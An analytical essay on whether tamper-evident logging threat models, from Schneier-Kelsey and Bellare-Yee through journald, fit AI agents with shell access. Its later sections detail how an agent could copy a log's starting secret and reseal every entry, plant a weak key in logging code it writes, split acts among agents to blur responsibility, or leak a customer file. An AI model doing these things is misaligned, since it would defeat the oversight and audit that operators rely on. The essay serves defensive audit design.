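# Whether threat models for tamper-evident logs fit a capable AI adversary

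## How tamper-evident logs work and how AI agents are recorded

A log is a running record of events on a computer system. A tamper-evident log is designed so that a later reader can detect changes to existing entries. Cryptographers have worked on such logs since the 1990s, mostly to defend against an intruder who breaks into an uncompromised machine and then edits the record to hide the break-in. Some operators now offer the same kind of log as an audit trail for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email service. Unlike the intruder, an agent works on the machine with the operator's permission and is active there from the first log entry.

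Suppose an operator gives an agent shell access, which lets it run any command its account permits, and has it clean up a company's servers overnight. A hash-chained log records its actions, and each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on everything before it. In the morning, an auditor runs the verification program, which reports no errors, and reads through about four hundred orderly entries. The auditor can conclude at most that nobody has changed those entries since the logging program sealed them. Even that depends on who could reach the keys during the night and whether a copy of the latest fingerprint was stored off-site. The check doesn't show whether the entries are true or whether any actions went unrecorded.

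People keep such records to find out afterwards what a machine did. The US Department of Defense's "Orange Book" of 1985, quoted in Hartung's *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, already required audit data to be protected so that investigators could work back from a security violation. A 1995 handbook from the US standards agency NIST gave the practical reason that intruders edit logs to cover their tracks. The other main use is resolving disputes. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have, and the firm has to establish what happened, whether the system followed policy, and who or what was responsible.

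The European Union's AI Act will also soon require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and supervise its operation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the requirement from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under the product legislation in the Act's Annex I. Whether an agent is covered therefore depends on its use or the product it belongs to. Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident or specify who should write them. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards, does call for tamper-evident audit records but has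 no legal force (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

### Hashes, keys and anchors

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called the hash value. Its key property, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, is that nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash value. The function is also one-way, meaning that anyone can quickly compute a document's hash value, but nobody can feasibly construct a document to fit a given value. Bayer and colleagues conclude from this that a hash value must come later than the document it represents.

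A hash chain uses that order to tie log entries together. The logger, meaning the program or machine that writes and seals the entries, computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. With H for the hash function, e_i for the i-th entry and ‖ for joining two strings, the rule is

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i),

starting from an agreed value h_0. Take a night with only three entries, and suppose that somebody later changes one word in the second. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

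| Entry | Text when sealed | Stored fingerprint | Text in the morning | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:10 opened backup folder | 7a3e | unchanged | 7a3e |
| 2 | 01:12 deleted backup.tar | c94b | 01:12 copied backup.tar | 1f60 |
| 3 | 01:15 ran the tests | 58d2 | unchanged | e7a9 |

The mismatch starts at entry 2 and continues to the end, because the third fingerprint depends on the second. Swapping two entries or removing one from the middle also breaks the chain, but removing entries from the end does not break it. If the forger deletes entry 3 and its fingerprint, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. Cryptographers call this truncation, and Hartung lists resisting it among the major difficulties in designing these schemes.

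A bigger weakness is that the hash function is public, so whoever can edit entry 2 can also overwrite c94b with 1f60 and 58d2 with e7a9, and the forged log then verifies. A bare hash chain catches only a careless forger, or one whose auditor kept the old final fingerprint. To catch anyone else, a design has to add a secret the forger doesn't know or a copy the forger can't reach.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag that the logger computes from an entry and a secret key. The auditor, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. Anyone with the key can produce valid tags, including the auditor, so a valid tag is evidence only to people who trust every key-holder. A digital signature uses two keys. The logger signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. Under the standard definition of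 a secure signature scheme, which Hartung sets out, a forger without the secret key cannot sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on other messages of the forger's choosing.

A valid signature shows that the logger wrote an entry only if nobody else has the secret key. Hartung points out that when a machine works alone, the key has to be stored on the same computer as the log. An attacker who takes over that computer also gets the key, and can edit the entries and sign them again. To counter this, some designs, including Schneier and Kelsey's from the late 1990s, continually replace the key and erase the old one.

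Anchoring works without a secret. The operator deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside party, which reveals any later rewriting of the entries it covers because the new chain no longer leads to the deposited value. If someone outside the company had received 58d2 at 01:16, the forged chain ending in e7a9 would have failed this check. Surety has run such a scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), and Surety's *Our Technology* page describes publishing a weekly summary hash in The New York Times. Bayer and colleagues had suggested newspapers because copies are kept in so many places that tampering becomes very difficult. They also described a use close to an agent log, in which a firm chains its own accounting records and sends the final value for each period to an outside service. Such a service can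 combine the hashes it receives in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single value remains to publish. Someone with one document among a million then needs to keep only about twenty hashes to prove that it was included.

An anchor protects only the entries logged before it. With weekly anchors, whoever controls the logger and its keys can rewrite up to a week of entries without leaving a trace in the chain.

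### What a verified log leaves open

None of these techniques stops anybody from changing a log. Vendors who write "tamper-proof" usually mean tamper-evident. The difference matters because an operator can detect that an agent deleted the whole log file and still have no record of what the agent did. Preventing changes requires other means, such as the write-once drives and continuous-paper printers Hartung mentions, which protect the log against anyone without physical access to them. Tampering is also detected only if somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that if an untrusted logger knows nobody will audit a particular entry, the log is by definition not tamper-evident.

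Even the printer records only what reaches it, so its log can have integrity without being complete. A log has integrity if its entries are the ones the logger originally wrote. It is complete if the logger recorded every event it should have. Zhao illustrates the difference with records constructed for teaching. A firm's agent sends documents by email and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The sealed log cannot be used to determine which of these happened, and Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that stronger sealing would not help.

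Completeness also depends on coverage, which is what the system's designers chose to record. A log of sent emails can include every email and still contain no trace of a file upload.

### The path of an agent's action

How much an agent can omit from its record or add to it depends on who writes the record and where. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The harness assembles instructions, memory and the user's request into a list of messages, sends the list to the model, and appends the model's output. If the output is a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command, the harness parses it, runs the tool with the given arguments, and appends the result. The harness then sends the longer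 list to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the harness reaches its step limit.

A record can arise at several points along this path.

| Point | What a record there can hold | Who writes it | Can an agent with shell access reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Messages sent and replies returned | The model provider, or a relay the operator runs | Not directly, if it sits on another machine |
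| Harness | Tool calls, results, approvals | The harness | Often, if both run under the same account |
| Tool and operating system | Commands, processes, opened files | The tool, or the system's own audit service | Depends on the account's rights |
| Gateway | Requests that passed through, such as emails | A component outside the agent's control | Only by breaking into the gateway |
| Effect | The delivered message, payment or changed file | The recipient, bank or other service | Local files yes, other parties' records no |

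In practice, the harness writes nearly all of an agent's record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote about itself. A language model made these judgments, citing file and line, and a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave only partial credit on the last. The harness need not be the only writer. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, and Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger at both points. A party that keeps such a record from outside the agent and its harness is a second writer.

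The harness can also miss much of what an agent with a shell does. One command can start a script that performs a hundred further actions, but the harness records only the command and any output it returns. The agent may also be able to reach the log file. In all four agent systems that Pirch and colleagues tested, the rules on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, so no separate barrier would protect the files from an attacker who subverted that code.

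Few of these systems keep tamper-evident records. Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed, and only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed is hardly the obstacle, since in their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But the scale covers only how entries are protected, not who wrote them, so a harness that signs its own account of events would get the top grade.

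### Threat models

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what it can do and when, and what stays trustworthy throughout. Rescorla, in *SSL and TLS*, explains the need for one with the example of an unbreakable safe. The safe's strength makes little difference if a hidden camera in the office films the papers whenever their owner takes them out.

The three-entry log's guarantee likewise has no definite meaning without a threat model. "An auditor can detect a change to entry 2" is true against an intruder who can edit the file but has neither the signing key nor access to the anchor. It is false against an intruder who has the key, unless the log was anchored between the writing of entry 2 and the edit. It may well be true against an attacker who already controlled the logger when it wrote entry 2, but it is useless there because that attacker never needs to change anything afterwards.

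Threat models also exclude some attackers. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes the Internet's standard threat model, which gives the attacker nearly complete control of the communications channel but assumes that the machines at either end are sound. The model describes protection against a compromised end machine as "extraordinarily difficult". An AI agent with a shell works on an end machine, which this model assumes is sound.

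The classic threat model for logs is called forward integrity. As Crosby and Wallach describe it, the logger is honest until it fails, and after that it may do anything. The design must protect entries written before the failure, but it may allow undetectable tampering with later ones. How useful this protection is to an auditor after a failure depends on four assumptions.

1. The attacker comes later. Some honest stretch of the log exists for the design to protect, whereas the overnight agent was there from the first entry.
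2. The logger writes honestly until then. It records what happened and leaves nothing out, although for most agents the logger is the harness that also carries out their actions.
3. Knowing the design does not help the attacker. Cryptographers assume that everyone knows the algorithms and that only the keys are secret, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. An agent that can read the logging code also learns which events it records and which it ignores.
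4. The logger seals entries, and somebody checks them, soon enough. The agent in the example had all night, and the auditor arrived in the morning.

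## The attacker who takes over an honest machine later

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity in November 1997, in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. Two months later, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) presented a full protocol based on the same idea. Both defend against an attacker who takes over a machine that was honest until then, and some designers of logs for AI agents still assume that attacker. For example, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers an adversary who compromises the agent's host at a takeover time t_c, and it follows Schneier and Kelsey in setting the limit of what its system can guarantee.

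### How the protocol seals an entry

An untrusted machine, U, keeps the log and communicates only occasionally with a trusted machine, T, in a secure location. One of Schneier and Kelsey's examples is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, whose tamper resistance keeps out most attackers but not all. The wallet occasionally connects to a bank's computer, and the bank wants the log to show tampering even when the tampering succeeded. The protocol also allows a verifier, V, to read some entries while they are still on U, but V must not be able to change them.

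Before logging starts, U and T have to share a random secret, A_0. In the simplest version, U generates it, signs it, encrypts it and sends it to T. T replies with a hash of what it received, and U logs the reply. From then on, T has a record that this log exists and which secret it started from, so an attacker can't later delete the whole file and pretend it never existed. If no valid reply arrives in time, U writes an entry giving the reason and closes the log, so even a failed start leaves a trace.

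For entry j, U holds the secret A_j, the data D_j and a label W_j, which gives the entry's type and so determines who may read it. U then goes through five steps.

1. It derives an encryption key, K_j = hash("Encryption Key", W_j, A_j), and encrypts D_j with it. Call the result E_j.
2. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = hash(Y_{j−1}, E_j, W_j).
3. It computes a tag on the chain value with the current secret: Z_j = MAC_{A_j}(Y_j).
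4. It writes W_j, E_j, Y_j and Z_j to the log.
5. It computes the next secret, A_{j+1} = hash("Increment Hash", A_j), and erases A_j and K_j.

Steps 2 and 3 are an ordinary hash chain with a MAC on top. The protection against a later takeover comes from step 5. Anyone who has A_5 can compute A_6, A_7 and every later secret, but cannot work back to A_4 because the hash function is one-way. T has A_0, so it can recompute the whole sequence. U has only the latest secret, and so does anyone who takes over U.

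The encryption key K_j is also derived from A_j by a one-way function. T can therefore give V the key for a single entry, and V can decrypt that entry without learning A_j, which V would need to forge a tag.

When the log is finished, U writes a closing entry with a timestamp and erases the last secret. After that, nobody on U can add a valid entry, or cut the log short and close it at an earlier point.

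### A takeover after entry 1,000

Suppose an attacker gains control of U just after U has sealed entry 1,000 and erased A_1000. The attacker finds entries 0 to 1,000 on the disk and A_1001 in memory. Entry 990 records the start of the break-in, and the attacker wants to remove it. Later, T receives the log, recomputes every secret from A_0 and checks every tag.

| What the attacker tries | What prevents it | What T finds |
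|---|---|---|
| Read entry 990 | K_990 comes from A_990, which U erased | Nothing, but the attempt fails |
| Change entry 990 | The attacker can recompute the chain but not the tags | Eleven wrong tags, from 990 to 1,000 |
| Delete entry 990 and close the gap | The entries after it carry tags for other positions and another chain | Wrong tags from position 990 on |
| Delete entries 990 to 1,000 and continue logging | The next entry needs A_990, and the attacker has only A_1001 onwards | A wrong tag at position 990 |
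| Delete the whole file | T has a record of the log's start | A missing log |
| Delete entries 990 to 1,000 and write nothing more | Nothing | A valid log that stops early, with no closing entry |
| Write false entries from 1,001 on | Nothing | A valid log |

When T detects a deletion, it can't recover the deleted text. Schneier and Kelsey observe that U may have done something illegitimate that left no proper record, or something legitimate whose record the attacker destroyed. An investigator has to find out which happened by other means.

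They also write that the attacker cannot create future entries. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the attacker has A_1001, the secret needed to create the next entry, and they concede in their conclusion that an attacker can keep logging. The statement is true for an attacker who has deleted a block of entries and wants to fill the gap.

If an attacker takes over after U writes entry 1,000 in step 4 but before it erases A_1000 in step 5, A_1000 is still in memory. According to a footnote in the paper, the latest entry is then not safe from deletion or manipulation. Only that entry is exposed, because this protocol changes the secret after every entry. In a design that keeps each key for longer, the attacker can rewrite every entry sealed under the current key.

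U must also succeed in erasing its old secrets. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues, 2025) points out that secure erasure is hard to guarantee and is a research topic of its own. If a forgotten backup of U's memory contained A_400, whoever found it could compute every later secret and forge the log from entry 400 on.

### The limits Schneier and Kelsey set

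Schneier and Kelsey state three limits before they describe the protocol. First, no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what U writes. Second, cryptographic methods cannot prevent the deletion of entries. They can only guarantee that T detects it, and only if U eventually communicates with T. Third, the protocol is worth using only where U has no reliable, constant, high-bandwidth channel to T. With such a channel, U would encrypt each entry as it was created and send it straight to T, where Schneier and Kelsey assume no attacker can change it.

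An AI agent that calls a model on another company's servers needs a network connection at every step. By Schneier and Kelsey's reasoning, its operator should normally send each log entry to a separate machine at once and use local sealing mainly to cover interruptions in the connection. This would protect the copies that arrive, but it wouldn't make the entries more accurate.

Schneier and Kelsey call U "untrusted" because they can't rule out a compromise, though they write that U "isn't generally expected to be compromised". The more often they expect takeovers, the more often U should report to T. If they expected one every minute, U would have to send its entries at least once or twice a minute and would be online almost all the time. They call the reporting frequency a "knob" that the system's architect can adjust, even while the system is running.

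Suppose U writes 100 entries an hour and reports to T every hour, and an attacker takes U over once a year on average. Entries that have reached T are safe, so the attacker can delete at most about the last 100 entries written before the takeover. Reporting every six minutes would reduce that to about ten. Whether the extra traffic is worthwhile depends on the annual rate of takeovers, and that rate is meaningful only if U is honest most of the time.

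The protocol protects entries written before the takeover time, t_c, but the log doesn't reliably show when t_c was. The paper calls this its primary limitation. It assumes the log will contain entries an intruder would want to remove, such as a warning of attempted tampering. An intruder who gets in without triggering a warning has nothing to remove, and the log continues normally, so T can't be certain that U was still honest at any given time. An attacker might even log a fake attack hours after the real one. If the real takeover came after entry 1,000 and the fake one appears at entry 1,400, an investigator who believes the log will trust 399 entries that the attacker controlled.

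### Bellare and Yee's forgery game

Schneier and Kelsey argue informally that their protocol is secure. Bellare and Yee wanted a definition of security precise enough to use in proofs, and they developed it further in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003). Their scheme divides time into stages and uses one key per stage. *EmLog* (2017) summarises the scheme as a chain of pseudorandom functions that produces each stage's key from the last. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the outputs of such a function from random values. The scheme aims to make it infeasible for someone who steals a key to alter past entries.

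Cryptographers usually define security through a game between an adversary and a challenger who runs the scheme. Dörre and Ottenhues describe one such game, adapted from Bellare and Yee's definitions.

The challenger generates a first key, K_0, and keeps it secret. The adversary can ask for a tag on any message, as often as it likes, and can tell the challenger to move on to the next stage. (An outsider often has this kind of influence over a real log, for example by sending a web server requests that it then records.) At a moment of its own choosing, in stage i, the adversary breaks in and receives the current key, K_i. It then has to produce a message m, a tag z and a stage number j. It wins if

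- j < i, so the forgery belongs to a stage before the break-in;
- Verify(K_j, m, z) = 1, so the tag is valid under that earlier key;
- the challenger never issued a tag on m in stage j.

Without the first condition, the adversary would always win, because K_i lets it tag anything from stage i onwards. The last condition stops it from winning by returning a tag it received honestly. A scheme is secure in this sense if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

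The rules let the adversary choose the messages, see valid tags before the break-in and choose when to break in. But until the break-in, the challenger tags exactly the messages it receives, changes keys when it should and erases the old ones. The rules require these steps, so the game doesn't cover a logger that lies in stage 0.

The security proof for this kind of scheme takes two steps, which Dörre and Ottenhues sketch for the Linux log they study. First, replace the keys of the stages before the break-in with truly random keys. If that noticeably changed the adversary's chance of winning, the adversary could serve as a test for telling generated keys from random ones. Then guess the stage in which it will forge. With n possible stages, a random guess is right with probability 1/n, and whenever it is right, a winning adversary has forged a tag for an ordinary MAC with a random key. Combining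 the steps gives the bound

P(adversary wins) ≤ ε_gen + n · ε_mac.

Here ε_gen is the greatest advantage an adversary can have in distinguishing the earlier keys, taken together, from random ones after stealing the generator's current state. The term ε_mac is the greatest chance of forging a tag under one random key that nobody has stolen. Both are maximums over adversaries with roughly the same computing time and number of tag requests as the one in the game.

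The factor n appears because the logger uses n keys and the adversary needs to forge under only one of them. In practice it weakens the bound only slightly. A year of fifteen-minute stages uses about 35,000 keys, so if the chance of forging under a single key is 2^−100, the second term is still only about 2^−85. The bound has no term for a key that survives erasure or for a false entry that the logger itself seals, because the proof assumes that neither happens.

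Each entry within a stage of Bellare and Yee's scheme has its own tag, so with tags alone, an attacker could delete an entry or swap two without forging anything. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes how the scheme prevents this by numbering the entries and ending each stage with a marker that gives their total. If stage 7 holds forty entries and the attacker deletes number 13, the numbering has a gap, and renumbering the rest would require new tags under the erased key K_7. If the attacker deletes number 40 instead, the marker still gives the total as forty. The stage in which the takeover happens has no marker yet, and the attacker has its key, so the attacker can change anything in it.

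Schneier and Kelsey don't need the numbers, because their chain fixes the order of the entries and their key changes with each one.

### Cutting off the end of the log

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in these early schemes. One is truncation, the sixth row of the table above. An intruder has a strong reason to truncate the log, since the last entries before a break-in are the most likely to describe it.

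Suppose that T last heard from U at entry 600 and now receives a log that ends at entry 989. T can't tell whether U ever wrote more entries. Ma and Tsudik argue that T could tell only if it were in constant contact with U or if U logged at a fixed rate, and most systems write an entry only when something happens. This qualifies the claim that Schneier and Kelsey make in 1998 and repeat in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), that an attacker finds earlier entries "impossible to undetectably modify or destroy".

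Truncation can expose the attacker, at least in Schneier and Kelsey's protocol. After cutting the log back to entry 989, the attacker can't produce a valid entry 990, so logging has to stop. A machine that is visibly working but has stopped logging looks suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the attacker can crash the machine after doctoring the log, so that the missing entries look like ordinary crash damage. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) credits Blass and Noubir with formalising this crash attack and showing that every secure logging system then in existence was vulnerable to it.

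Ma and Tsudik also count Bellare and Yee's scheme as open to truncation. End-of-stage markers can prevent truncation of completed stages if each stage covers a fixed period of time and the verifier requires a marker for every stage that has passed. Dörre and Ottenhues show this for journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default. Its sealing feature wrote no seal for a period without entries, so a verifier couldn't tell a quiet period from a deleted one. An attacker could cut off sealed periods and resume logging. Dörre and Ottenhues designed a version that seals every period, empty or not, and proved that an attacker can't remove anything from periods completed before the break-in, though the period of the break-in remains unprotected. The developers adopted a weaker form of the fix, which still allows some truncation if the logging service had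 stopped during the last completed period.

Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to keep one running tag for the whole log. In a simplified notation, the logger computes

μ_j = H(μ_{j−1} ‖ MAC_{A_j}(L_j)),

where L_j is the new entry, and then erases both the previous running tag and the entry's individual tag. An attacker who cuts the log back to entry 989 would need μ_989, which the logger erased when it sealed entry 990. Nobody can compute it backwards from μ_1000. The drawback is that a verifier interested in one entry has to check the entire log, and a failed check doesn't show which entry is at fault.

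They also tested three versions that use signatures, so anyone can verify the log. Hartung later broke two of the three in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (2017) and found the errors in their security proofs. The third was the slowest, taking 30 milliseconds per entry and about five and a half minutes to verify 10,000 entries on a laptop of the time.

Simpler remedies store the log's length somewhere the attacker can't reach. The verification program in *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' genome-engineering work, accepts an entry count and a latest fingerprint that the operator has kept elsewhere. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, mention signing a counter that goes up with each entry, which requires a second signature. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that untrusted machines log one another's latest chain values, which wallets could do whenever they exchange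 money. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor a fingerprint on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

### Deceiving a reader before the full check

The other weakness that Ma and Tsudik found, delayed detection, affects a verifier, V, who reads the log before T has the full copy. V can't check the tags without T, because the secrets needed to verify them would also let V forge them. V therefore checks the hash chain and sends only the last chain value and its tag to T for approval.

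Suppose again that U last reported at entry 600, and that the attacker takes over after entry 1,000. V takes a copy at entry 1,200. By then the attacker has altered entries between 601 and 1,000 and recomputed the chain through them, but left their old tags, which are now invalid. The attacker has also sealed entries 1,001 to 1,200 with the correct secrets, on top of the false chain. V finds the chain consistent. T computes A_1200, checks the last tag and finds it valid. V therefore reads a false history that T has approved, possibly during an investigation.

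Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct tag on any chain value is essentially a tag on all the entries before it. That is true only while the machine that computes the last tag is honest, and after a takeover the attacker computes that tag.

Ma and Tsudik say that T will detect the alteration once it has the full log and checks every tag. They add in a footnote that Schneier and Kelsey never mention such a check, and the 1998 paper describes T validating a closed log with the chain and the final tag. If the log were unencrypted, T would then accept the altered entries too, so the example above has it check every tag. Ma and Tsudik leave encryption out of their analysis, but it makes the attack harder. The attacker in the example also lacks K_601 to K_1000, and with a suitable cipher could only turn those entries into gibberish.

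Journald had a closely related flaw in its verification program, although its keys and tags worked as designed. The program checked whether a key had sealed entries from after its own period, but not whether it had sealed entries from before it. An intruder with the current key could therefore rewrite any part of the past log, seal it with that key and pass verification. Dörre and Ottenhues found that the flaw had existed since the sealing feature was introduced in 2012, and the developers fixed it in a version released in December 2023.

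Public-key signatures let V verify a log without asking T. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the ability to create a log from the ability to verify it, so V can check every signature directly but can't forge one. Ma and Tsudik accept that this prevents delayed-detection attacks, though not truncation attacks. Their own running-tag scheme with shared keys doesn't fully prevent delayed detection, because a dishonest verifier who holds the verification key can alter the log and mislead other verifiers until T checks it.

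### The guarantee and its premises

A verifier who checks every tag will detect any change to an entry whose key the logger erased before t_c, except with negligible probability. If the verifier also knows how far the log should extend, they will detect the removal of such an entry from the end of the log, with the same exception.

This depends on the hash function and the MAC being secure, and on several conditions that no proof can supply:

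- T received the starting secret before any attacker reached U, and T itself stays trustworthy.
- U really erased each old key, leaving no copy in a backup or elsewhere in memory.
- The log eventually reaches a verifier, whose software checks that each entry carries the right key for its position or period.
- U was honest until t_c.

Yavuz and colleagues trace the last condition to Bellare and Yee's 1997 model, in which loggers are "honest until they are compromised". An honest logger must also record what happened, because the forgery game starts from the messages that the challenger receives and cannot represent an event that nobody submitted. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder. In a 2006 email quoted in the mailing-list thread *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey warned that sealing a log helps only if the machine was honest when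 it wrote the entries.

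## What it means for an agent to be present from the start

An agent can be at work from the first log entry and the logger can still be honest, as long as the agent doesn't control the program that writes and seals the entries. The table lists five positions an agent can be in and how each affects forward integrity, the guarantee that protects entries sealed before the takeover time, t_c. "Empty" means the guarantee is true but covers no entries. "Fails" means somebody can change entries that the guarantee is supposed to protect.

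| | The agent's position | Forward integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It only causes events that an honest logger records | Holds | The classical attacker can already choose what goes into the log |
| 2 | It runs on the logging machine without privileges | Holds | If it gains privileges later, that is an ordinary takeover |
| 3 | It holds the logger's keys or administrator rights from entry 0 | Empty | No entry is older than the takeover |
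| 4 | Its own harness writes the record | Holds or empty | The result depends on whether the agent can alter the harness |
| 5 | It wrote or maintains the logging code | Fails | The program may not carry out the protocol that the proof describes |

### A hostile agent and an honest logger

An agent that can only cause events has no more power than the forgery game already allows. In that game, the adversary chooses the messages from the first stage on and sees a valid tag for each one. An agent whose emails all pass through a gateway on another machine likewise decides what the gateway logs, starting with entry 0, so the security bound applies to it unchanged. It is weaker than the adversary in the game because it never receives a key.

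Such an agent can still make an accurate log hard to interpret. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of agents, uses the term "attribution laundering" for splitting an act among redundant agents so that none of them seems necessary to the outcome. If two agents each email the same confidential file to an outsider, the file would have leaked even if only one of them had sent it. An investigator who checks whether each agent was necessary to the leak will find that neither was. The log correctly shows both emails, and stronger sealing would not make it easier to decide who was responsible.

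An agent with an ordinary account on the logging machine can't normally read the logger's memory or write to its files if the logger runs under a different account. Suppose the agent starts at 22:00 and gains administrator rights at 02:10, when the log has 400 entries. Then t_c is 02:10, and those 400 entries are as well protected as they would be against an outside intruder.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the log's storage is large enough that filling it is not a problem. This classical assumption is fragile even here, because an agent allowed to write files can fill a shared disk without special rights unless the operator has set a limit.

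Many current agents also lack the separation that this position requires. Pirch and colleagues tested whether someone who could only send messages to an agent could gain write access to its log files. The attack worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw within three attempts each, and failed on Nanobot. They didn't test whether a verifier would have noticed a change to a sealed log. Still, an operator can't conclude that an agent has no access to its log just because the operator never granted it.

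### A takeover at entry 0

Now suppose that the agent has administrator rights on the logging machine, U, from the beginning. If t_c counts the entries that U sealed before the takeover, and the numbering starts at 0, forward integrity protects the set

P = { j : j < t_c }.

When an attacker arrives after entry 1,000, t_c is 1,001 and P contains entries 0 to 1,000. When the agent is in control from entry 0, t_c is 0 and P is empty.

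The forgery game leads to the same result. The adversary wins only by forging a tag for a stage earlier than the one in which it breaks in. If it breaks in at stage 0, there is no earlier stage, so its chance of winning is zero. In that case every scheme passes the test, even one that puts the same tag on every entry. An agent in control from entry 0 could therefore rewrite all of a log that has proven forward integrity.

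An agent with administrator rights from the start can easily rewrite the log. An honest logger erases A_0, the starting secret in Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, after computing A_1, but the agent can copy A_0 first. From A_0 it can compute every later secret, and from each secret A_j the encryption key and a valid tag for any text. To change entry 40 in a log with entries 0 to 999, it edits the entry, recomputes the hash chain from there on, and computes new tags with A_40 to A_999. The trusted machine, T, derives the same secrets from A_0 and finds every tag valid. The protocol also allows T to generate A_0 and send it to the logging machine, U, but the agent could still copy it on arrival.

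The agent could leave the log accurate for weeks and use its copy of A_0 only when it had something to hide. Nothing in the log would show that it had made the copy. Resealing the log would also be quick. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured about 39 microseconds per event for recording a plain hash chain of 100,000 events on one processor core. At that rate, the agent could reseal the whole chain in about four seconds.

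Schneier and Kelsey exclude this case at least once. In a variant of their protocol, someone registers a new log with T by reading a short hash over the telephone. They write that this resists practical attacks that do not involve compromising U before the log file exists.

Only evidence held outside U limits an agent that has A_0. Let s_j be the time at which U sealed entry j, and a_j the time at which a copy of the entry, or an anchor covering it, reached an outside party. If the agent alters its log at time x, and t_c is now a clock time as well, the entries it can't change undetected are

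{ j : s_j < t_c } ∪ { j : a_j ≤ x }.

For an agent in control from the start, the first set is empty, so only the copied or anchored entries are safe. If T received everything up to entry 600 before the agent began rewriting, the agent can change entries from 601 on. T can restore the original text from its copies, whereas with anchors alone it could only tell that something had changed.

The entries that T holds may have been false when U sent them, but early delivery makes lying harder because the agent has to commit to a version before it knows what other evidence will turn up. If the agent reported at 01:15 that it had only run the tests, and a customer's mail server later shows an email it sent at 01:14, it can no longer revise its report to account for the email.

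### When the harness or the agent's code keeps the record

When the harness writes the record, sealed entries have the classical protection only if the agent's tool calls can't modify the harness, read its keys or reach its log. If the agent can copy the keys with a shell command from the start, it is effectively in control from entry 0 and no entries are protected.

An outsider who receives only the log can't tell which is the case, because the tags are valid either way. The same problem affects the three frameworks in Dai and colleagues' survey that kept an append-only log about themselves. Their operators would have to supply separate evidence of how they isolated the harness.

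An agent that wrote the logging code may not need access to the machine's keys. Suppose the code was meant to draw A_0 at random, but the agent made it derive A_0 from the clock time in microseconds. Every log the program produces still verifies correctly. Any person or agent who knows about the shortcut, and can see from the log in which second it started, has at most a million values to try and can check each against the first entry's tag. Once they have A_0, they need only write access to the file to forge the entire log, even months after the agent finished its programming task.

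Neither the forgery game nor its proof covers this, because the game has the challenger run the scheme as written. The guarantee fails even though nobody took over the logging machine. An independent review of the code could restore the guarantee if it included the verification program. The missing check in journald's verifier, unfixed from 2012 to 2023, shows that a small defect of this kind can last for years even when nobody planted it.

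### An agent with no break-in to date

After an ordinary break-in, an investigator tries to establish the time of compromise, t_c, then relies on the entries before it and doubts the ones after it. t_c exists even if the log does not reveal it. If an agent's aims were wrong from the beginning, perhaps because of its training, there was no break-in and so there is no t_c to find.

An agent with administrator rights might work for three weeks without apparent problems, then send a customer file to a stranger on day 22. An investigator who treats day 22 as the takeover will trust the log entries from the first 21 days, even though the same model had the same rights then. Day 22 may be the first time the agent had an opportunity, or the first time anyone noticed.

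It helps to separate two dates. Let t_aim be the time from which the agent pursues aims that its operator would reject, and t_access the time from which it is able to control the logger. The logger is in hostile hands only once both times have passed, so

t_c = max(t_aim, t_access).

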